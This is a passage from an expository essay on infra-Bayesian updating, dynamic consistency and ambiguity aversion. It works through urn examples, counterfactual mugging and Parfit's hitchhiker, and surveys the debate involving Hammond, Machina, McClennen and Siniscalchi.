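With more states, the bends can take more complicated shapes. But if the agent starts from a plain prior set and every discarded state pays the same amount $y$, all the pairs still give the same value to a sure $y$ on $E$ after the update, because receiving $y$ everywhere has expected value $y$ under every prior. In a maxmin preference, all the probabilities give the same value to any sure payoff, but the update guarantees this only for $y$.

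A bend can even remain after the agent has learned the state. Suppose it hears "not yellow" and then learns that the ball is red, with yellow's payoff still counted as 1/2 and black's as any fixed amount. A payoff of $x$ on red is then worth

$$\min\left\{ \tfrac{5}{4}x,\; \tfrac{3}{4}x + \tfrac{1}{4} \right\}.$$

A sure payoff of 1/2 has a value of 5/8, even though the colour is no longer uncertain. This doesn't make the agent's choices on red worse, because a higher payoff still has a higher value.

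### Constants and penalties

The constant term of an a-measure closely resembles the penalty in a variational preference. Both are non-negative numbers added to an expectation, and in both cases the smallest is zero. But the measure in a variational preference must have a total of 1, while the measure in an a-measure need not. Li identifies variational preferences by translation invariance, which means that adding the same amount to every payoff raises the value of an act by that amount. The updated urn agent lacks this property. When yellow pays 1/2, raising a sure payoff from 0 to 1/2 adds 9/16 to its value, and raising it from 1/2 to 1 adds 7/16.

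Dividing each pair by its own total would give a variational preference, but a different one from the agent's. The 50-ball pair would become (4/9, 5/9) with a constant of 0, and the 30-ball pair (4/7, 3/7) with a constant of 1/7. The bet on red would then be worth 5/9 and the coin toss 1/2, so the agent would abandon its planned toss. The agent needs the information in the unequal totals to keep its plan.

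A constant also differs in meaning from a penalty. A penalty expresses doubt about a distribution, but the urn agent takes the priors with 30 and 50 red balls equally seriously. The 30-red prior has a constant of 1/8 only because it gave yellow a higher probability and yellow would have paid something. If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would have been zero.

An agent can have both kinds of number at once if it has variational preferences before the news. Write $k = h(0_E g)$ for the amount that the update subtracts and $P = P^g_h(E)$ for the stake in $E$. Li's rule and the infra-Bayesian rule then value an act at

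$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Li:} \quad & \min_{p:\,p(E)>0} \left\{ E_p[f \mid E] + \frac{c(p)}{p(E)} \right\},\\
\text{infra-Bayesian:} \quad & \min_{p} \left\{ \frac{p(f_E 0)}{P} + \frac{c(p) + p(0_E g) - k}{P} \right\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Li's rule rescales each distribution so that its total is 1 again. The infra-Bayesian rule divides everything by the same $P$, so a distribution that made $E$ likely keeps a larger total than one that made it unlikely. The infra-Bayesian rule also adds the value of the discarded branch to the penalty.

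For the penalised urn agent, whose penalty is 3(*a* − 1/3)², the infra-Bayesian update with yellow paying 1/2 gives

$$h(f) = \tfrac{1}{2} f_B + \tfrac{5}{8} f_R - \tfrac{1}{8} f_R^2.$$

The weight on an extra unit of red falls smoothly from 5/8 to 3/8 as red's payoff rises, while for the maxmin agent it falls all at once at 1/2. Each bet is worth 1/2, and the toss is worth 17/32.

Hanany and Klibanoff construct an update for variational preferences that protects the plan and stays variational. The agent picks a distribution $r$ that gives its plan the lowest penalised value and that also supports the plan against the available alternatives. For any distribution $q$ on $E$, let $q \otimes r$ be the distribution that follows $q$ within $E$ and agrees with $r$ about everything else, including the probability of $E$. The new penalty is

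$$c'(q) = \frac{1}{r(E)} \left( c(q \otimes r) - \min_{q'} c(q' \otimes r) \right).$$

Like the infra-Bayesian update, this rule subtracts one common amount and divides by one common factor. But all the distributions it considers give $E$ the same probability and the discarded branch the same value, so their totals are all equal, and so are their constants.

A drawback of the rule is that it can discard a lot of ambiguity. When yellow pays 1/2 and the agent plans to toss the coin, $r$ must give black and red the same probability. Black is known to have probability 1/3, so $r$ is the prior with 40 red balls, which gives each colour 1/3. After the news, the agent gives black and red a probability of 1/2 each and is indifferent between the toss and the two bets, although it strictly preferred the toss before. The infra-Bayesian agent still strictly prefers the toss, but its preferences are no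 longer variational.

### When a plain set stays plain

An infradistribution is crisp if it is equivalent to a plain set of probabilities. A crisp belief stays crisp after an update if all the priors give $E$ the same positive probability and give the discarded branch the same expected value. If $g$ is constant outside $E$, it is enough for the priors to agree on the probability of $E$, because the discarded branch then has the same expected value under every prior.

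The urn meets these conditions if the agent learns "not black" instead of "not yellow". Every prior gives "not black" probability 2/3, and black is the only state it excludes. Whatever black pays, the updated belief is a set of probabilities in which the probability of red ranges from 3/8 to 5/8, as it does under prior-by-prior updating.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the priors disagree about the probability of "not yellow", but updating on it still gives a crisp result when yellow pays 0 or 1.

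If the set of priors is rectangular, the updated ranking is still maxmin, but the updated values can have a kink. The value of $f_E g$ before the news rises with $v$, the prior-by-prior value of $f$ given $E$, as long as every prior gives $E$ a positive probability. The infra-Bayesian update only shifts and rescales this value, so whatever $g$ is, the agent ranks acts on $E$ as it would after updating prior by prior. Unless all the priors agree on the probability of $E$, there is a kink where $v$ equals the prior-by-prior value of $g$ given $E^c$, because the worst case switches from the highest probability of $E$ to the lowest as $v$ rises past that point.

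The enlarged urn set, in which the probability of "not yellow" and the share of black vary independently, shows the effect. With yellow paying 1/2, the updated value is $9v/8$ up to $v = 1/2$ and $7v/8 + 1/8$ above it. The value of a bet on black rises from 4/9 to 1/2, that of a bet on red from 3/7 to 27/56, and that of a sure 1/2 to 9/16. The sure payoff has the same strange value as before, but here we can treat it as a change of units.

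With multiplier preferences, too, the infra-Bayesian agent ranks acts as if it had applied Bayes' rule to its reference distribution, although sure payoffs no longer have their ordinary values.

The bent values matter again if the agent has probabilities for several hypotheses, because it then averages the values that the hypotheses give each act. Replacing one hypothesis's values with others that rank acts the same way can change the average and therefore the agent's choice.

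### What $g = 0$ and $g = 1$ preserve

A crisp belief has three properties, which Kosoy and Appel name separately because an infradistribution can have one without the others.

| Type | How values respond | Pairs that determine the values |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Halving every payoff halves the value | Constant of 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | Halving every payoff's shortfall from 1 halves the value's shortfall from 1 | Total plus constant equals 1 |
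| C-additive | Adding an amount to every payoff adds it to the value | Total of 1 |

Halving stands for any rescaling here. Any two of these properties imply the third, and the belief is then crisp.

An update with $g = 0$ preserves homogeneity. The discarded branch adds nothing to the constants, so they stay zero if they were zero before. An update with $g = 1$ preserves cohomogeneity. If a belief is cohomogeneous before the update, each pair that determines its values assigns the value 1 to a payoff of 1 in every state. The first two operations preserve this because the states outside $E$ also pay 1, and the shift and rescaling preserve it too. In the urn example with yellow paying 1, the pairs have totals of 7/9 and 1 and constants of 2/9 and 0, so each pair's total and constant add up to 1. With yellow paying 1/2, the urn agent's updated belief has none of the three properties.

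Cohomogeneous beliefs are easier to interpret. We can read a total of 7/9 with a constant of 2/9 as a 7/9 chance that the agent's act determines its payoff and a 2/9 chance that it receives the best possible payoff whatever it does. With $g = 0$, the 50-ball pair has a total of 9/7, which can't be a chance because it exceeds 1. We could instead use the confidence formula to interpret the pair, but then the agent has the most confidence in the priors that made the observation least likely.

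An agent that always uses $g = 0$ stays homogeneous through any number of updates, and one that always uses $g = 1$ stays cohomogeneous. Using $g = 1$ for one observation and $g = 0$ for the next is equivalent to a single update in which $g$ is 1 on some discarded states and 0 on others. Such an update generally preserves neither property.

With finitely many states, nearly every infradistribution can be obtained by updating a set of probability distributions. Take any infradistribution on $E$ given by pairs $(m, b)$, each a measure and a constant, for which $m(E) + b$ is bounded. Add two states outside $E$, and let $g$ equal 1 at the first and 0 at the second. For some small $\varepsilon > 0$, each pair defines a probability distribution that assigns the measure $\varepsilon m$ to $E$, probability $\varepsilon b$ to the first added state, and the remaining probability to the second. These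 distributions form the prior set. Updating it on $E$ moves $\varepsilon b$ into the constant, subtracts nothing and divides by $\varepsilon$, which recovers every original pair.

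## Where the off-history utility comes from

So far the off-history utility $g$ has been given, as the payoff on yellow. An agent that acts and observes over time has to work out what it would have received on another branch. That depends on how it values outcomes, what it would have done there, and sometimes how someone else predicted it would behave on the actual branch.

### Histories, policies and belief functions

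*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a sequel to Kosoy and Appel's account of the update, extends the rule to such agents. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. A policy fixes the agent's action after every history it can reach, while a partial policy leaves some of these actions open. An ordinary environment assigns each policy a probability distribution over histories. A belief function generalises this by assigning each partial policy a set of a-measures over the histories where that policy stops specifying actions, or over complete histories if it never stops.

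The sets for different policies must be consistent with one another. In particular, changing what the agent does in the very distant future must have only a small effect on what happens now. A predictor can therefore fill a box if it expects the agent to behave in some way for the next 100 rounds, but it cannot require the agent to behave that way for ever. This condition ensures that a best policy exists.

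To update on a history $z$, the agent needs its utility function $U$, which supplies $g$, and an off-history policy $\pi_0$, which covers everything except what it does after $z$. It then joins $\pi_0$ to each way of continuing after $z$ and evaluates the resulting policies. Write $V_\pi(f)$ for the lowest value that the a-measures for policy $\pi$ give to $f$, and $0_z U$ for the payoffs that equal 0 on histories beginning with $z$ and $U$ on all others. The value of a continuation $\sigma$ is then

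$$V(\sigma \mid z) = \frac{V_{\pi_0\sigma}(U) - k}{P}, \qquad k = \min_{\tau} V_{\pi_0\tau}(0_z U), \qquad P = \max_{\tau} V_{\pi_0\tau}(1_z U) - k,$$

where $\tau$ runs over all continuations. Since $k$ and $P$ are the same for every $\sigma$, the agent ranks continuations after $z$ exactly as it ranked the corresponding whole policies at the start.

In the urn example, suppose that if the ball is yellow, the agent gets a utility of 1 if it claims a prize after hearing "yellow" and 0 if it doesn't. This utility function is fixed, but after hearing "not yellow", the agent should bet on red if its policy was to claim the prize after "yellow", and on black if it wasn't.

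### Counterfactual mugging

In the urn, the agent's bet does not affect what yellow pays, but in a problem called counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice after one outcome affects its payoff after the other. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for some money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows all this.

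Let the agent's utility be 0.2 if no money changes hands, 0.1 if it pays, and 1 if it receives the reward.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Measure on tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility after tails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Constant from heads | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value before the toss | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Value after tails, common normalisation | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Value after tails, each policy normalised separately | 0.1 | 0.2 |

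Normalising both policies together subtracts the smaller constant, 0.1, from both values and divides by 0.9. The value of paying still includes most of the reward the policy would have earned on heads, so the agent pays. Normalising each policy separately would subtract that policy's own constant and divide by 1/2, which would leave only the payoffs after tails, and the agent would refuse. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* normalises the belief function as a whole because normalising the policies one at a time would break dynamic consistency.

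Each policy has a single probability distribution, so there is no worst case to consider and ambiguity does not affect this result. If heads paid a fixed amount $y$ whatever the agent's policy, both constants would be $y/2$ and would cancel, as a fixed $g$ always does for a single probability distribution. In counterfactual mugging, the utility of each history is also fixed, but the agent's policy determines which history follows heads. The reward affects the choice only because the constants differ between policies and the agent scores all policies on one scale.

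The same holds for any single environment that depends continuously on the policy. The infra-Bayesian agent then makes the same choices as an updateless agent, which picks the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated before any observation. With a set of such environments, it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility, provided that policy changes in the distant future have uniformly small effects across the set.

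Appel now prefers to skip normalisation when combining several updates. Skipping it here would leave the scores at 0.55 and 0.2. The choice of policy would be the same, because normalisation shifts and scales every policy's score in the same way.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Another problem of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to the city only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on arrival. The agent is now in the city and can refuse.

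In Appel's version, the prediction is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert is worth 0, surviving and paying is worth 0.4, and surviving without paying is worth 0.5. An agent whose policy is to pay survives with probability 0.99 and scores 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, while one whose policy is to refuse survives with probability 0.01 and scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Both constants are 0 because the agent dies in the discarded branch.

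Here the two policies have equal constants and totals of 0.99 and 0.01, whereas in counterfactual mugging the totals were equal and the constants differed. Ordinary conditioning would raise both totals to 1, so the agent would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse.

The agent's decision to pay also depends on the discarded branch having a low value. If being left in the desert were worth $d$, the constants would be 0.01$d$ for paying and 0.99$d$ for refusing. The agent would pay only if $d$ were below about 0.399, just under the 0.4 it gets by surviving and paying.

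Translating the problem into a purely causal form can distort it. In that form, the prediction is a fixed fact and the agent gets a bonus for contradicting it. But an agent wrongly expected to refuse to pay rarely reaches the city, so it rarely gets the chance to prove the driver wrong.

Both analyses give the agent a correct model of the predictor from the start. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls this a kind of cheating and says a more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

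### Updating on the agent's own action

Some hypotheses describe the whole world, including the agent, and don't take a policy as an input. To evaluate an action under such a hypothesis, the agent has to update on taking it. Appel argues that the agent's utility function is then the wrong $g$, because an agent that has decided on one action has no reason to care what would have happened if it had taken another. Appel uses $g = 1$ instead.

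Giving the unrealised branch a utility of 1 can go badly wrong with a single probability distribution. Suppose the distribution gives "left" a probability of 0.99 and "right" 0.01, and that left has utility 0.5 and right has utility 0. Before any normalisation, left scores 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505 and right scores 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The agent goes right only because right was so unlikely.

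Appel fixes this by leaving the agent's choice ambiguous. If the set contains one distribution that assigns probability 1 to left and another that assigns probability 1 to right, each action gets its lowest score under the distribution that predicted it, so left scores 0.5 and right scores 0.

### What the agent has to know

The constants take little memory, since each a-measure has only one, however many branches the agent has discarded. Calculating them is harder, because the agent needs the expected utility of every branch that an observation rules out. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, the first observation alone rules out 524,288 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. An agent that planned for every sequence in advance can reuse its calculations, but one that plans as it goes must evaluate branches it will never enter.

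The agent must also know what it would have done on those branches. In the earlier coin-toss example of dilation, a buyer offers 0.4 after the toss for a bet whose chance of winning is then between 3/8 and 5/8.

| After heads | After tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0.5 |
| Keep | Sell | 0.3875 |
| Sell | Keep | 0.3875 |
| Sell | Sell | 0.4 |

After heads, an agent that assumes it would have kept the bet after tails keeps it, because keeping on both branches has a value of 0.5 and keeping on only one has a value of 0.3875. If it assumes it would have sold, it sells, because selling on both has a value of 0.4. The same is true after tails, so an agent that expects to sell can confirm its expectation on both branches and never move to the better policy of keeping the bet. The dynamic consistency theorem doesn't prevent this, because it compares continuations while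 holding the rest of the policy fixed. To be sure of keeping the bet, the agent has to compare whole policies. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* notes that real agents don't know their entire off-history policy and describes the requirement as a theoretical gold standard.

An agent can also be wrong about what a discarded branch would have paid. Suppose yellow pays $y$, and the agent can choose its probability of betting on black. The best probability is $1 - y$, because red and yellow then have the same expected payoff and the number of red balls doesn't matter. If the agent believes yellow pays $\hat{y}$, it bets on black with probability $1 - \hat{y}$ and loses $|\hat{y} - y|/12$, as judged before the draw.

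So a small error causes only a small loss here. An agent that updates prior by prior always tosses a fair coin, which would be right if yellow paid 1/2. Estimating $y$ is therefore better than ignoring it if the estimate is closer to the truth than 1/2 is. More generally, if the agent misjudges a constant $g$, its loss is at most the size of the error times the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that its priors give the event, so there is no loss if the priors all agree on that probability.

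Errors can lose more utility when the discarded payoff depends on the agent's policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent refuses to pay if it thinks the reward is worth less than 0.3. If the reward is really worth 1, refusing lowers the value of its policy before the toss from 0.55 to 0.2. If the agent believes in a reward that doesn't exist, paying lowers the value from 0.2 to 0.15.

Since the updated belief depends on $g$, two agents with the same priors and the same news can end up with different beliefs, and agents with different goals can't simply share an updated belief. An urn agent that expected 1 from yellow can't correct its updated belief if it later learns that yellow would have paid 0, because that belief no longer contains the original range of 30 to 50 red balls. The agent has to return to its original priors.

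### Whether learning needs the update

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if infra-Bayesian agents needed the update to learn. Kosoy has doubted that they do, and puts good learning algorithms ahead of a good update rule. Kosoy is also unsure how general the beliefs need to be, and Kosoy's early results on learning pointed to a class even narrower than plain sets of probabilities.

The theory's definition of learning supports the doubt. An agent's regret under a hypothesis is the worst-case value of the best policy minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls a collection of hypotheses learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each rate of time discounting, whose regret tends to zero under every hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. If a collection is learnable, an agent that gives every hypothesis in it nonzero prior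 probability learns it by following the best policy under that prior. Both the definition and this result concern whole policies chosen at the start. The update is a way to carry out such a policy step by step, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that uses the update. It handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent takes $g$ from its own return over a whole history, and moves the expected return of ruled-out histories into the constants. To save memory, it stores only the extreme points of each set, like the corners of a polygon. This works because the update is linear and creates no new extreme points.

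Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an ambiguous environment. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. A comparison with classical learners can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of choosing by the worst case. Problems this small also don't test how much computation it takes to evaluate discarded branches over a long future.

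The work that proves regret bounds instead uses plain sets of probability distributions, without constants. Kosoy introduced its setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and Appel and Kosoy renamed it "robust bandits" in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In each round, the learner picks an option, called an arm. An adversary then picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The learner does not know the true hypothesis, and its regret is measured against the best worst-case reward it could secure in every round if it did.

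Kosoy's 2024 paper described a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, but gave no guarantee about its computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a learner can achieve nearly the same regret in polynomial time, and showed that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard.

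Their simplest learner, with regret of about $T^{2/3}$, learns without the infra-Bayesian update and never calculates what it would have received from outcomes that did not occur. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it considers possible for each arm. It first tries any arm for which it has no possible outcomes yet, and otherwise plays the arm with the best worst case. After playing an arm for a block of rounds, it enlarges the ellipsoid if the observed average lies outside it.

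In this setting, the adversary chooses afresh in every round, so the set of possible processes under a known hypothesis is rectangular. An agent that uses plain sets and updates prior by prior therefore keeps its plans. But the guarantee is correspondingly modest. Suppose the learner bets on black or red in every round, yellow pays 0, and the true hypothesis allows 30 to 50 red balls each time. The learner is then guaranteed an average of about 1/3, the value of betting on black. If the urn held 50 red balls in every round, betting on red would earn 5/12 on average, but a learner could satisfy the guarantee without ever discovering this.

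## Whether branches that can no longer happen should count

Keeping track of discarded branches is wasted work if they should not influence the agent. The best-known argument for ignoring them comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who derived expected utility from conditions on behaviour in decision trees.

### Hammond's premises

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point. The trees may contain chance events with known probabilities and events with unknown ones. Three premises do most of the work:

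1. Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever their shapes.
2. A subtree is a problem in its own right. At any choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the tree began there.
3. The rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the available consequences.

These premises hold exactly when the agent has a complete and transitive ranking for each event, each ranking satisfies independence, and the rankings for different events are linked by the sure-thing principle. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. If, finally, a state matters only through what the agent receives in it, the agent has subjective probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.

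The proofs use small trees. Suppose *x* is acceptable from a menu that also contains *y*. Now consider a tree that offers the same menu but puts *x* and *y* together behind a later choice point. By the first premise, the agent must still be willing to end up with *x*, so it must be willing to pick *x* at the later point. By the second, it would then pick *x* from a menu of just *x* and *y*. Choices from large menus therefore follow the agent's ranking of pairs. Putting a chance event before the choice between *x* and *y* gives independence, and putting an event of unknown probability there gives the sure-thing principle, as in the two urn trees.

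The infra-Bayesian agent rejects only the second premise. It ranks whole plans by their payoffs in each state, so it makes the same choice from the same set of plans however a tree arranges them, as long as it compares whole policies. Its ranking of plans is complete, transitive and continuous, and applies to any finite tree. When the stake in an event is zero, the update fails, but every continuation then gives the whole plan the same value, so the agent can choose any of them.

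Hammond's premises have a similar problem when a branch has probability zero. Nothing the agent does there changes the prospects of its plan, so every choice there is acceptable. The second premise then makes the agent indifferent between all consequences everywhere. Hammond avoids this by excluding zero probabilities. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that the earlier work did not treat zero-probability events satisfactorily and introduces other kinds of probability to handle them.

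McClennen separated the ideas that Hammond's principle combines. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he relates the principle to four conditions. They require that the agent judges plans by their prospects, that the shape of the tree does not affect that judgement, that the agent carries out the plan it judged best, and that it chooses within a subtree as if the subtree were the whole problem. McClennen gives up the fourth condition, which he calls separability, and keeps the other three.

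### Machina's reply

Machina argued in 1989 that the second premise assumes what Hammond needs to prove. Treating the rest of the tree as irrelevant assumes that the agent's preferences separate across branches, which people who reject expected utility deny. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes this reply and finds it compelling.

In Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright. Expected utility rules this out, because it makes a toss between two equally good outcomes only as good as either one. Benjamin loses the toss. He then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. He is right if we ignore the branch in which he won, but his mother replies that he has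 already had his chance.

Her answer fits her original preferences. If she gives Abigail the treat now, each child had a 1/2 chance of getting it before the toss. A policy of tossing again whenever Benjamin loses would have given him a 3/4 chance and Abigail 1/4.

A defender of Hammond can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without one" are different consequences. If the tree lists them separately, she can satisfy all the premises. But the urn agent can likewise treat "black, when yellow would have paid 1" and "black, when yellow would have paid 0" as different consequences, and Hammond's theorem then no longer requires the same bet in both trees. The third premise also becomes hard to accept, because it would cover trees in which the agent gets "black, when yellow would have paid 1" although yellow pays 0.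 So the theorem rules out the urn choices only if we have already decided that unrealised payoffs are not part of a consequence.

However, the example doesn't settle the case of ambiguity, because Benjamin is a real child who had a real chance, while the urn agent owes nothing to anyone in the yellow branch. Machina's more general point is that a risk the agent has run is used up but still relevant, much as lunch affects what someone wants for dinner.

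Hammond later gave the argument a different foundation in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which requires that an agent's behaviour in every finite tree be explainable as avoiding consequences it could have predicted it would regret. Hammond's model is Savage's story of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

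The new version proves much the same theorem, and Machina's objection still applies. Hammond assumes that each event has a single relation that determines which of two consequences is regrettable. An agent whose ranking after "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid has no such relation. The car buyer makes a mistake because the price of the car doesn't affect what the radio is worth to him, but the yellow payoff matters to the urn agent because it determines which bet completes a hedge.

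### Keeping to a plan

McClennen's case for plan-keeping rests on how such agents fare. In the earlier offer to fix the bet for 0.05, the foresighted and plan-keeping agents both end up betting on red, but only the foresighted one pays, so the plan-keeping agent is better off by 0.05 whatever colour comes up. The earlier comparisons judged the agents by the value of their prospects before the draw. This one is stronger because it doesn't depend on when we value the prospects.

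Relatedly, Hanany and Klibanoff argue that if an agent had to adopt an update rule in advance, it would pick a dynamically consistent one, because such a rule gives it the best prospects as judged beforehand.

Neither argument explains what would motivate the agent to keep the plan when it has to choose. If its updated preferences favour black, keeping the plan means acting against them. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this conflict because its updated preferences favour red. But someone who doubts that it should keep the plan will also doubt that it should have those preferences.

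### Where the tree begins

If discarded branches count, a choice today can depend on events long past. Suppose that years ago a fair coin toss determined which bet on the urn the agent would get. The coin landed heads, so the agent may now bet on black or red, this time without any news about the ball. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have got a bet on yellow.

Judged from before the toss, a plan to bet on black after heads wins with probability

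$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - a\right),$$

which is lowest with 50 red balls, at 7/24. A plan to bet on red wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{2}{3} - a) = \tfrac{1}{3}$ for every *a*. The agent therefore bets on red. Another agent with the same priors about the urn, whose tree begins after the toss, compares 1/3 for black with 1/4 for red and bets on black. The two agents face exactly the same possibilities from now on.

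The best answer is that most old branches don't affect the choice. If tails had paid a fixed amount, that branch would have added the same value to both plans under every prior, and the agent would have bet on black. An old branch matters only if the agent's priors connect it with something the agent is still unsure about, as they connect the bet on yellow with the number of red balls. The agent also doesn't need to remember old branches separately, because successive infra-Bayesian updates carry their value forward in the constants.

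It is still unclear where the first belief comes from. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically* cites Machina's remark that today's preference is the update of yesterday's. A modeller who begins with a plain prior set therefore assumes that nothing earlier matters. Hanany and Klibanoff's version of dynamic consistency gives the tree a more natural beginning because it requires the agent to keep only the plans it made. An agent that never considered tails has no plan for tails to keep. As a result, two people with the same evidence and goals may bet differently because one started planning earlier. Ordinary Bayesian agents can also disagree because they started with different priors, but not because of what they would have won had past events gone differently.

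### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. They suggest instead that people who make the Ellsberg choices are misapplying rules of thumb that work well when someone else can rig the odds.

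The urn example shows why keeping old payoffs looks like honouring a sunk cost. Suppose that before the draw, the agent buys a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the ticket is worthless and the money is gone, yet the agent bets on red because it bought the ticket.

The ticket's price makes no difference, though. It lowers the payoff in every state by the same amount, which never changes how a maxmin agent ranks its plans, so the agent would also bet on red if the ticket had been a gift. People who honour sunk costs typically do so because of what they have spent. This agent bets on red because red and yellow together have a known chance, and it already planned to when it bought the ticket. Owning the ticket raises the value of its prospects from 1/3 to 2/3, but only to 7/12 for an agent that will bet on black anyway. An agent that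 would ignore the ticket once it became worthless should therefore pay less for it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent distorts its beliefs to fit its earlier actions and has no other reason to do so. In his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that such an agent's preferences are supposed to depend on its past actions, so the objection only expresses the critics' taste. This defends the rule's coherence but doesn't provide the motive the critics asked for. The agent does have a motive if it wants to carry out its best plan, as the ticket example shows.

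The dispute about information concerns an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in any proportion. As with the earlier urn, when yellow pays 1, an agent that updates prior by prior plans to bet on red but switches to black if it hears "not yellow". Judged beforehand, the switch lowers the value of its bet from 2/3 to 1/3, so an agent that foresees this refuses the information.

Siniscalchi accepts this description but denies that it is absurd. If the agent could commit itself to red, hearing the news would do it no harm. Refusing the news gives it a commitment that it could not otherwise make, which is worth 1/3 here. On this view, the agent gives up information only because commitment is worth more.

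The title refers to three things that a theory of choice under ambiguity might offer: full freedom in the attitudes it can represent, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two in full. Siniscalchi keeps the first two and gives up dynamic consistency, so his agents use foresight to settle conflicts between their earlier and later preferences. He shares some of the critics' misgivings about dropping consequentialism, and agrees with them that naive agents are irrational, because naivety can lead to strictly dominated choices. He thinks that preferences are rational if they are transitive, avoid such choices, and are ones the agent would stand by after thinking them over.

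This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't favour Siniscalchi's own choice of two. An agent could also reflect on its plan-keeping and endorse it. And the foresighted agent that pays 0.05 to fix its bet ends up with less in every state than if it had kept its plan for free. A defender of foresight can say that this agent never had the free option, because it would have switched to black. McClennen holds that a rational agent does have that option, and much of the disagreement is about whether he is right.

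### A reason to care now

Once the agent learns "not yellow", it knows it will never receive what yellow would have paid. A critic can ask why it should give up the better bet for a hedge that no longer protects it. The objection is stronger in counterfactual mugging, where the agent hands over money because of a reward it knows it won't get.

In the urn example, one can reply that the critic hasn't shown which bet is better, because the original preferences don't rank black and red without a payoff for yellow. An agent that updates prior by prior has to add a ranking that ignores yellow, so it goes beyond its original preferences too. This reply doesn't work in counterfactual mugging, where keeping the money is clearly better from that point on. The agent can justify paying only by the value of the whole policy.

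*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the claim that agents with non-separable preferences end up badly off by their own lights. The paper argues that if such an agent values prospects for their own sake, for instance because it wants its plan to be hedged, its choices over time do not show that it is irrational. It also argues that an agent that values prospects only for the outcomes they may lead to can avoid the choices that would leave it badly off.

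Gustafsson (2022) takes the opposite side and defends every axiom of expected utility with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent where it started but with less money, even though it preferred to make each trade. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will swap A for C, swap C for B, and then pay to swap B for A.

An agent that chooses the best whole plan and keeps to it is safe from any series of trades that it has foreseen. If some available plan paid at least a fixed amount more in every state, its worst-case expected utility would be higher, and the agent would have chosen it. A money pump can therefore threaten this agent only if it includes offers the agent did not plan for, or if there is a separate argument that the agent should treat each offer as a fresh problem. The second possibility brings us back to Hammond's second premise.

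### When others live in the other branches

A different kind of argument starts from the fact that a branch closed to one individual may be open to others. Li reports an evolutionary model by Sadowski and Sarver (2019) in which the update rule that maximises long-run population growth is dynamically consistent for certain ambiguity-averse preferences, including multiplier and confidence preferences.

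Suppose each member of a large population draws a ball from the same urn and puts it back. Each member learns whether its ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. A win brings three offspring and a loss none. The urn holds 30 red balls in half of the generations and 50 in the other half. Since growth compounds across generations, the long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of the average number of offspring per member in the two kinds of generation.

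| Offspring from a yellow ball | Everyone else bets on | Average offspring, 30 red balls | Average offspring, 50 red balls | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Red | 3/4 | 5/4 | 0.968 |
| 3 | Black | 9/4 | 7/4 | 1.984 |
| 3 | Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |

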